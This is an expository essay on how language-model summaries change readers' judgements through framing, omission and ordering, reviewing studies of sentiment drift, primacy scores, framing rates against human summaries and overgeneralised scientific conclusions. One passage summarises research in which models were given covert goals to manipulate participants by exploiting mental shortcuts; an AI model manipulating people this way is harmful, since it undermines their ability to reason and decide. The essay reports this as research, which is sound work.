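# How language-model text biases its readers, and how to measure how often it does

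## How wording, order and omission change a reader's judgement

Large language models summarise product reviews and news stories, rewrite articles, and answer questions about history or law, and people read the results instead of the original sources. Such a text can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a different impression from the original. Researchers in computer science, psychology and political communication study how often models change content in this way and whether this changes people's judgements.

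In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) show a customer's review of a Samsung tablet alongside a summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The customer finds the tablet fun and useful for the price, loves the apps and the choice of wallpaper, and describes it as light, attractive and at times very fast. The customer also complains about the 8 GB of storage, an extra drive that fails half the time, connection problems, weak speakers and a battery that drains quickly, and is returning the tablet. The four-sentence summary keeps only half a sentence of praise, for customisation and apps. The rest lists faults and ends with the return. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify both texts, and it labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

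The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the tablet's price, speed and weight, a couple of complaints, and the customer's remark about still enjoying the tablet most of the time. Whether this amounts to distortion is less clear than the two labels suggest. The customer did return the tablet, so a reader who only wants to know whether the buyer was satisfied gets the right answer. But a reader who wants a light, fast tablet for streaming, and cares little about storage, misses the facts that would have counted in its favour.

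The word "bias" has several meanings in this literature. First, a model's own reasoning can be biased. Models may, for instance, change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options, and *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) measures several biases of this kind. Second, a text can differ from its source in tone, emphasis or fact, as the tablet summary does. This is content alteration. Third, a reader's judgement can shift because of what the text contains or leaves out. The second and third meanings, and the link between them, matter most to people who rely on model output.

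Showing that a model's bias in tests affects its readers requires separate evidence. A model that favours the first option in a quiz may still summarise a short review fairly, while a model without that habit may leave out the praise simply because its summary is limited to four sentences. In either case, the reader's judgement may not change. In the July 2025 version of their study, Alessa and colleagues measured only the text and stated that they assumed an effect on the user. The version published that December, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, adds an experiment on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the team recruited 70 people and chose examples with extreme changes of framing.

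### Rewording the same facts

Framing means using wording, emphasis or omission to make one interpretation of the same facts stand out. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. In the version that 152 students read, one programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme.

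Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The certain programme was chosen by 22%, and the gamble by 78%. Both options had the same outcomes as in the first version, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the two gambles also match. The change of wording therefore reduced the share choosing the certain programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

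They explain this with prospect theory, a model of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a neutral starting point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the starting point at 600 deaths, so people see every survivor as a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so they see every victim as a loss.

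A rough calculation shows why this is enough to reverse the choice. Let the square root of the number of lives stand in for their felt value:

- Counted in lives saved, the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2. Certainty is more attractive.
- Counted in deaths, the certain loss weighs √400, or 20, and the gamble weighs ⅔ × √600, or about 16.3. The gamble is less painful.

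The full theory also makes losses loom larger than gains and replaces the probabilities with "decision weights", but the reversal appears without either refinement.

### Choosing what to stress and what to leave out

The two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent, which makes the experiment unusually clean. Most framing outside the laboratory also changes what information the reader gets. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes equivalence frames, which express the same information in different terms, from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of an issue. For example, a politician talking about homelessness can stress a child's right to safe housing or the cost of running emergency shelters. Both points may be true, but they are different claims. Brugman cites a review of framing experiments in political communication in which only about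 one frame in ten was an equivalence frame.

The standard account of emphasis is Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Placement and repetition both do this, and Entman holds that omissions may guide an audience as much as what the text includes. In survey research he cites on AIDS, a majority of the public supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

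Model summaries mostly frame by omission, because a summary is shorter than its source and must leave something out. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give an example from news. The human-written summary of a BBC article reports that a study found sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi accept that both versions can be compatible with the facts. But the model's summary omits the study and the names of the animals, which were the news, and adds the judgement that the matter is a scandal.

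Alessa and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman as grounds for assuming that a change of framing affects the user. However, the students given the disease problem in 1981 had all the relevant information whichever version they read, while someone who reads only the tablet summary does not. An omission could have a larger effect than a rewording, because the reader cannot recover the missing facts, or almost no effect, because those facts were of no interest. We cannot tell which from the 1981 percentages, so the disease problem is limited as evidence about how omissions by models affect readers.

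Entman argues that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so a frame that researchers detect in a text "does not guarantee" any influence on what the audience thinks. He also criticises researchers who add up positive and negative statements and infer the overall meaning from the totals, without asking which statements stand out. Giving a mixed review a single sentiment label raises a similar problem. A peer reviewer of the submission by Alessa and colleagues pointed out that many texts mix good and bad points, but the method forces one label on each.

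Accurate text can still change a reader's judgement. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which chatbots' history summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, even when the information was correct and the question neutral.

Brugman, drawing on work by Sher and McKenzie, notes that logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters favour a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, hints at their own view, and a listener may sensibly use the hint. Model summaries complicate this inference. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the tablet summary in the first person, as if the customer were still speaking. A reader would naturally take its tone for the customer's own, though the customer chose neither the tone nor which details the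 summary included.

### Order, prior belief and authority

A primacy effect occurs when people give extra weight to what they encounter first, and a recency effect when they give it to what they encounter last. The order of points in generated text could trigger either effect. Alessa and colleagues study a slightly different problem, in which a model may draw too heavily on one part of its source, so that the reader never sees the rest. This is a problem of omission, however the reader responds to order. They test for it by checking whether summaries resemble the opening of the source more than its middle. A model can also favour the end of its source. Most of the tablet summary comes from the customer's last paragraph, and almost all the praise in the middle is missing.

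Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. A model could reinforce it by hallucinating, or presenting a false statement as fact, in a way that supports a belief in the user's question. Authority bias is the tendency to trust a source because it appears expert. A model could trigger it by writing fluently and confidently, because many people already treat it as knowledgeable.

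Alessa and colleagues illustrate both tendencies with a user who asks a model whether and when a particular law passed. If the answer is wrong, a user with strong prior views may accept it because it fits those views, and a user with no views may accept it because the model seems knowledgeable. The wording of the answer can be identical in both cases, so inspecting it can show that it is wrong but not which tendency, if any, it triggers. To find that out, researchers need to know what the reader already believed and how much the reader trusted the system. In the July version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues present these tendencies as assumptions based on earlier psychology.

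### Bias that nobody intended

Nobody asked GPT-3.5-turbo to put people off the tablet, which separates this case from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In the paper's account, rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is the harmful kind of persuasion, which gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that aims to create a false belief.

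The mental shortcuts in that definition include the ones described above. A sentence that relies on a reader's trust in experts might be part of a deliberate campaign or an accident of training, and the wording alone may not show which. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed, but researchers can make some progress without settling that question if they look at the model's instructions. Bias is latent if the model shows it without being asked to, and prompted if it follows from an instruction to take a side. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, every model that talked to participants had a covert goal, even when its instructions did not call for manipulative techniques, so those experiments are about prompted bias.

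The distinction also changes what counts as harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because the process does not respect the person's ability to deliberate. They therefore record how often a model uses manipulative cues as well as what happens to people's beliefs. Their argument hardly applies when nobody tried to manipulate the reader, as with the tablet summary. The objection to latent bias has to rest mainly on its consequences for readers, which makes it more important to measure them.

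### Compared with what?

Induced bias occurs when a reader judges something differently after reading a text than the same reader would have after reading a stated reference text, and no difference in the facts justifies the shift. If a reader changes their view because a model's summary corrects an error in its source, the shift is not bias, because the corrected fact justifies it. No experiment can compare the same reader's fresh judgements of both texts, because a person who has read one cannot then read the other as if for the first time. Researchers instead give the texts to comparable groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their two versions of the disease problem.

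The definition measures distance from a chosen text, not from the truth. A reader who decides against buying the tablet because of the summary may have avoided a poor purchase, but the shift would still count relative to the full review.

This is why every measurement needs a reference text to compare the model's output with, and the choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose a human editor had cut the tablet review to one line about a customer returning the device for lack of storage. The model's summary shows a shift from neutral to negative when compared with the full review, but no shift when compared with the editor's line, and it might even seem favourable by comparison.

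Alessa and colleagues use the original review or interview as the standard for judging a summary, so they count every change the model made, including those any summariser would have to make. One peer reviewer objected that a shift of emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgement, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review summary ought to keep the reviewer's sentiment, that all parts of an interview are equally valid, and that human summarisers are not an option at the scale at which companies deploy models. The area chair, who weighed the reviews, accepted the point about product reviews but not the one about interviews, because if every part were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization". That seems right. The original is a fair standard for a summary of a customer's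 opinion, but a much weaker one for a summary of an hour-long interview in which some answers matter more than others.

Pastorino and Moosavi compare model summaries with human-written summaries of the same articles. This comparison directly shows how models differ from people, but it treats the human summaries as the norm, and human writers frame things too. When a model answers a question about history, there is no source document to compare the answer with, so a Wikipedia entry on the same event can serve as the reference. The result then depends on how even-handed that entry is.

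A study can also compare a model with no AI at all. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read information cards instead of talking to a model. The researchers had selected cards that favoured one option, just as they had told the models to argue for one side. A gap between the groups therefore measures what a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading material. Someone who read it as the difference between a slanted model and a balanced text could easily underestimate how far both groups had moved.

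## Counting summaries that change the tone or emphasis of their source

One way to measure content alteration is to label the tone of a text, label the tone of its summary, and count how often the two labels differ. Alessa and colleagues did this for Amazon reviews of electronics and for NPR and CNN interviews, which they took from a collection of transcripts called MediaSum. They used 1,000 texts of each kind and proceeded as follows:

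1. They kept to texts of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that even the model with the shortest input limit could take in a whole text.
2. Each model wrote one summary of each text, up to 500 tokens long. The researchers turned randomness off, so a second run should give much the same summary.
3. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative.
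4. An embedding model, which turns texts into numbers, measured how closely each summary resembled the beginning, middle and end of its source.

The July version of the study covers four models: GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama models from Meta, and Phi-3-mini from Microsoft. After a peer reviewer asked about other model families, the team added Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma-3-27B from Google. The number before the "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training. All the open models in the study are small by current standards.

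It is unclear which reviews the team used. The July version describes a random sample, but in their replies to reviewers Alessa and colleagues say they took the 1,000 longest reviews under the limit, because earlier work had found stronger primacy effects in long texts. They give an average length of 2,180 tokens for the reviews and 1,166 for the interviews. The shortest of those 1,000 reviews has 790 tokens, but the tablet review has only about 220 words, which fits a random sample better. If the team did use the longest reviews, the results may not hold for the few sentences most customers write.

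### The framing-change fraction

The framing-change fraction, φ, is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

n is the number of summaries, and I equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a model summarises five reviews. The summaries of two positive reviews and one negative review have the same labels as the reviews. A third positive review gets a neutral summary, and a neutral review, like the tablet review, gets a negative one. Two of the five labels have changed, so φ is 40%.

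A small shift from positive to neutral adds as much to φ as a reversal from positive to negative. Shifts in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out, so a model can have a high φ without making the tone more positive or more negative overall. Changes within a label add nothing, so a summary that turns strong praise into mild approval may count as faithful. The labels come from a model judge, which matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 test reviews, so some of the counted changes will be labelling errors.

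| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

With 1,000 summaries, chance can move a figure near 15% by about two percentage points either way, so the first three models are effectively tied on reviews. Phi-3 is well outside that range. Gemma changed the label more often than either Llama model on both kinds of text, even though it is by far the largest of the open models.

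The study's best-known number is an average of the percentages in this table. In July, Alessa and colleagues reported that models changed the sentiment in 21.86% of cases, which is the mean of the eight percentages for the first four models. In the December version, they reported 26.42%, the mean of all twelve. The rise comes entirely from adding Qwen and Gemma, whose four percentages average 35.5%.

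This unweighted mean depends on which models the study includes, and Phi-3 counts as much as GPT-3.5-turbo, however many people used each. The mean also combines reviews with interviews. UC San Diego announced that summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, but that figure covers both. The six models average 22.4% for reviews and 30.5% for interviews.

### Which way the tone moves

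Alessa and colleagues also break the total down by direction for the first four models. Each percentage below is a share of all 1,000 summaries in its row, so the six shifts in a row add up to the model's φ.

| Texts and model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Neutral to negative | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
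| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 21.2% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Interviews, Llama-3-8B | 2.3% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Interviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
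| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 2.4% | 13.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

On reviews, the most common shift for every model was from positive to neutral. This shift accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between Phi-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Shifts to neutral, from either positive or negative, made up between 66% and 81% of all the changes to reviews, so an altered summary was usually blander than its source.

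The tablet summary, which went from neutral to negative, is therefore an unusual case. Only 0.5% of GPT-3.5-turbo's review summaries shifted that way. The shifts that the team later tested on readers, from neutral or negative to positive, are also uncommon. Together they make up about 4% of review summaries for each of the four models. The 26.42% is the rate of a more common change, so it can't be combined with the effect on purchases, which was measured on these rarer shifts.

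Interviews show a different pattern. Nearly as many summaries gained a negative tone as lost one. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.2% went from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare. An interview can cover several subjects in different tones, so the summary's label may depend on which subjects it keeps. That could produce shifts in both directions even if the model has no general tendency toward either, although the counts alone cannot confirm this.

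The percentages are shares of all reviews, so they also don't measure how likely a positive review is to lose its label. If 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive, GPT-3.5-turbo's 7.4% would mean it toned down 74 of those 700, or about one in nine.

### Why summaries turn neutral

Researchers have since named the pull towards neutral "sentiment drift" and looked for its cause in training. After a model has learned to write from examples, developers often refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that as this stage proceeds, summaries become more factually correct but use fewer intensifiers and evaluative adjectives. A model might call a situation "deeply concerning" before this stage but give a neutral statement of fact afterwards. The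 paper's explanation is that models learn to avoid controversial outputs and suppress emotional content.

*Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) presents evidence that KL regularisation, a penalty developers usually add when refining a model, is a primary cause of the loss of sentiment. The penalty grows as the model's word choices move away from those of an earlier version. The paper proposes a modified penalty that takes sentiment into account.

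The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the earlier version wrote more emotively, a penalty for departing from it should slow the drift rather than cause it. The answer may depend on how each team set up its training. Neither explanation accounts for the interview summaries that went from neutral to negative, which made up roughly a third of all changes to interviews for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models.

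### The same count on browsers in 2026

The San Diego study used models that are now old and prompts written by its researchers. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested summarisers in the form that people use. They opened news pages in Google Chrome (which runs Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet, used the default button or prompt to request a summary, and saved the result. They collected the summaries in February and March 2026 and ended up with 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, each summarised by all three browsers.

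A classifier labelled each article and each summary as negative or not. On average, 34.8% of the negative articles got a summary that was no longer negative, while 8.8% of the other articles got a negative one. These are shares of the articles with a given starting label, unlike the figures in the San Diego table, but it is easy to convert them. Of the articles, 49.1% were negative and 50.9% were not, so the share of summaries whose label changed is:

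0.491 × 34.8% + 0.509 × 8.8% ≈ 21.6%

This is close to the July average of 21.86%, but the two figures are hard to compare. Xia and colleagues used two labels where Alessa and colleagues used three, so they could not detect a shift from positive to neutral. They also used a different classifier, which agreed with a human annotator on 85% of a small sample. The direction of change is more informative than the total. Nearly four-fifths of the changes removed negativity, whereas on interviews the older models had added it almost as often as they removed it.

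GPT-5.2 rated the articles and the browsers' summaries for anger and fear. By its ratings, the browsers reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 2.3% of those that did not. For fear, the figures were 21.2% and 11.7% across the browsers, and 17% and 14% in Comet. A single sentiment label would combine the large reduction in anger with the much smaller and less consistent reduction in fear.

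The researchers also read the 159 articles whose summaries were more negative than the original in all three browsers, and the 70 whose summaries were more fearful. They found little sign of invented material. The summaries had usually moved the criticism or threat nearer the start and dropped the context that softened it. One MSNBC article covered a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend" cheques in 20 paragraphs, with background, arithmetic and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by saying the cheques would almost certainly never arrive. In another case, the only notable difference was the order of events. The article began with a fire being brought under control and then explained how it started, while the summaries began with the outbreak and were rated more fearful.

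The DOGE summaries put the conclusion first, which is perhaps what a busy reader wants. They also show how a change of emphasis can change the tone, so it makes sense to measure emphasis separately.

### The primacy score

To measure emphasis, Alessa and colleagues split the source into three equal parts and run each part and the summary through the embedding model multilingual-E5. The model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b, treated as vectors, is a·b / (|a| × |b|), which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

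A summary counts as showing primacy if its similarity to the beginning exceeds its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. The primacy score, ψ, is the share of such summaries:

ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05)

Four invented summaries show how this works:

| Summary | Beginning | Middle | End | Beginning minus middle | Counts as primacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
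| A | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.06 | Yes |
| B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 | No |
| C | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Yes |
| D | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.01 | No |

Two of the four pass the test, so ψ is 50%. Summary C is closest to the end of its source but still counts as favouring the beginning, because the formula leaves out the last third. The score therefore measures only how often models neglect the middle in favour of the beginning.

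The results for real summaries are below. The average gap is the mean similarity to the beginning minus the mean similarity to the middle.

| Model | Primacy score, reviews | Average gap, reviews | Primacy score, interviews | Average gap, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 0.022 | 6.1% | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 0.018 | 4.0% | 0.013 |
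| Phi-3-mini | 5.4% | 0.014 | 4.9% | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 0.025 | 13.0% | 0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.7% | 0.028 | 17.6% | 0.023 |

Every average leans towards the beginning, but by much less than the 0.05 margin, so the score counts only the minority of summaries that are lopsided enough to exceed it. The team chose the margin as a rule of thumb, and a smaller one would have raised every score. As with framing, the headline figure rose between versions, from 5.94% to 10.12%, because the later mean included Qwen and Gemma.

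These scores are not enough to show that the two newer models have a much stronger preference for openings. When Alessa and colleagues added an instruction to stay unbiased and cover the whole text, Llama-3-8B's score on reviews rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, about the same as Gemma's without any such instruction. Its summaries also became more similar to all three parts of the source. Since a slight change to the prompt tripled the score, the metric is sensitive to something besides the model's habits, possibly the length of the summary. This may also explain some of the difference between the four original models and the two newer ones.

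The statistical tests are a further sign that not all the numbers come from the same run. In their replies, Alessa and colleagues test whether the gap between beginning and middle is real, and report a t-statistic of 19.9 for Phi-3 on interviews. This statistic compares the average gap with how much the gap varies between summaries. The July table has an average gap of 0.001, with 4.9% of summaries above 0.05. Those few summaries alone create so much variation that t could not exceed about 6, even allowing for rounding. The tests probably used a later set of summaries or similarities. The lean towards the beginning may well be real, but the tests do not confirm the published averages.

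Even a reliable score would not explain why summaries resemble the opening of their source. A reviewer may start with the overall verdict, and a radio host usually introduces the guest and the subject, so a careful human summariser would draw on those passages too. To isolate any bias the model has toward openings, researchers have to reorder the material and see whether the summary changes with it.

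Counting these summaries is simple when the input is several articles on the same event. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) finds a clear primacy effect, in which summaries align more closely with the article that comes first in the input, above all in meaning. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also varies the order, putting a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first, and finds almost no difference. ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary, typically changed by less than 0.02.

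The choice of measure may account for part of this disagreement. Two summaries can share the same number of words with a reference text but draw on different articles, so a word-overlap score could miss a shift that a comparison of meaning would detect. The models tested also differ. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large recent models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are much less affected by order than small ones, and that models that reason at length before answering are almost unaffected. These results make it plausible that current models also summarise long texts more evenly, but the tests used multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents rather than summaries.

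### The fact-checking test and its 60% figure

The third measurement in the San Diego study covers how models answer questions about events later than their training data, not how they summarize. Alessa and colleagues collected 2,801 descriptions of political news from outlets including Reuters, the BBC and *The New York Times*, all from after April 2025, when the tested models' training data had already ended. Another language model wrote a negated version of each description, and the team checked these by hand. For example, "the court upheld the law" might become "the court did not uphold the law". For comparison, the team did the same with 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020.

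The models saw one description at a time and had to answer "True" or "False". They had no web search and could not reply that they did not know. Strict accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model accepted the true version and rejected the negated one.

| Model | True items right, old news | Negated items right, old news | Both right, old news | True items right, recent news | Negated items right, recent news | Both right, recent news |
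|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 46% | 26% | 75% | 42% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48% | 58% | 19% | 35% | 72% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 14% | 97% | 12% | 9% | 98% | 8% |

According to the abstract of the December version, models "hallucinate" on 60.33% of questions about events after their cutoff. This is the average error rate on the true recent items, of which the three original models got 25%, 65% and 91% wrong. (The July abstract gives 57.33%, which does not match that version's table.) Alessa and colleagues describe their December figures as averages across all tested models, but this one still equals the average of the original three.

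This error rate is a badly one-sided measure of hallucination. A model that answered "True" to everything would score 0% and one that answered "False" to everything would score 100%, though neither would be separating true items from false ones. Phi-3 comes close to answering "False" to everything. It rejected 91% of the true recent items and 98% of the negated ones, and it contributes more than any other model to the headline figure. The same calculation gives an average error of 54.7% on news from 2016 to 2020. Moving to recent events added fewer than six percentage points, so the cutoff is not the main problem.

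Strict accuracy is the better measure because a model cannot do well on it by always giving the same answer. Tossing a coin for each item would get both versions right 25% of the time, and all three models scored below that on recent news. However, they were not systematically mistaken. The table implies that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer to a recent story and its negation in about 75% of pairs, usually accepting both. When its answers differed, it was right about five times out of six.

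Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* applied the 60% figure to the wrong task. It reported that the chatbots hallucinated 60% of the time when users asked questions about the reviews. Nobody in the study asked the models questions about the reviews, and the figure does not measure errors in product summaries.

It is also a poor guide to assistants that can look up the news. The test forced small models to guess at events they could not have known about, so its results apply only to those models. Made-up claims are much rarer when a summariser is given the article. Xia and colleagues checked 880 sentences from 90 browser summaries by hand and found made-up claims in nine. But each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained a made-up claim.

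## How often models frame the facts compared with human writers

People also change a text's tone and emphasis when they summarise it. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary only with its source, so we cannot tell from their counts whether a person would have done better. To find out, we would need human summaries of the same texts.

### One sentence per BBC article

Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark for this comparison and gave it the same name as their paper, Frame In, Frame Out. It uses XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a human writer. The 15,499 model summaries, from 27 systems, come from two earlier studies. Those studies used different parts of XSum, so each has its own human baseline.

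A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by using evaluative words, assigning responsibility or leaving something out. It counts as not framed if it conveys the core event without such an interpretation. In the South African meat example, the model's summary is framed and the human one is not. A summary that faithfully keeps the article's angle can also count as framed, because the label describes the summary and not how it differs from the article.

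Three model judges (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) labelled every summary, and the majority decided. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled 320 summaries by hand, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury and the experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.616. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

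If the jury and the experts each called half the summaries framed, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.616 would mean that they agreed on about 81%. That agreement is high enough to compare large groups of summaries, but too low to trust the label on any single one. Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the jury's totals, and the rates below are corrected.

About 53% of human-written summaries of political news count as framed, the highest rate of the six topics, and 31% of those on health and science, the lowest. Framing is therefore a normal part of news writing, and a rate of 50% on politics would not be unusual for a model. But nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rate on politics. Many also exceeded the human rate for health and science, where readers probably expect a plain account.

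Smaller models such as BART and FLAN-T5 often framed less than people did. Pastorino and Moosavi don't count this as a success, because a summary may be too badly written to convey any interpretation. Within a family of models, the larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Training seems to matter more. Models with extra training on XSum framed less often than their base versions, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). That training used the BBC's own summaries, so part of the gap between models and people may be a difference in house style.

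Length might also explain the difference, but the reported figures are puzzling. The paper reports an average of 147 words for framed texts and 83 for unframed ones, yet the human summary in the meat example has only 19 words. It has 105 characters, so the averages would make more sense as character counts. If they are word counts, many systems wrote far more than one sentence, which gave them more room for framing than the BBC's writers had. Pastorino and Moosavi found only a weak correlation between length and framing (0.19), so length is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

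Much of this is out of date, because the 27 systems include GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BART and T5, and even GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old. The ranking of systems and the contrast between small and large models describe software that few people still use for summaries. The result on extra training is also less relevant now, because readers mostly ask a general-purpose assistant. The finding most worth testing again on current models is that fluent general-purpose systems framed the facts more often than professional writers did.

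Newer studies suggest that model output is blander, but they measure political lean rather than framing in general. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate and summarise news, and found a pervasive drift towards the political centre in both tasks. In the browser study by Xia and colleagues, 94.7% of politically neutral articles received neutral summaries. However, a summary can be framed without leaning left or right, as with the "growing scandal" over meat. Xia and colleagues also had no human summaries for comparison, so their results don't contradict the older benchmark.

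### Scientific findings that grow in the summary

The right emphasis for each fact in a news story is hard to define exactly, but a scientific finding has a more definite scope because the paper states who took part, what they received and for how long. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether summaries keep to that scope. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized 100 full-length clinical articles.

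Two experts read the results claims in every text and looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without a number or quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present-tense claims** extend a result beyond the sample. A paper reported that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
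- **Recommendations** turn a result into advice, for example from "patients benefit from this therapy" to "doctors should recommend it".

A text counts as having a generalised conclusion if it contains at least one of these. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing where they came from. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas between 0.79 and 0.95. These are well above the framing jury's 0.616, probably because grammar is easier to judge than interpretation.

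The overall overgeneralisation score is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the number of originals with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so its score is 45 percentage points. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusion in 48 summaries and narrowed it in 3. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this score, but not in the framing-change fraction.

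The table gives the scores on medical abstracts for three prompts. The first only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
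| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

These scores understate how often the worst models broadened a restricted conclusion, because only 80 of the abstracts had one. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of those 80, or 89%.

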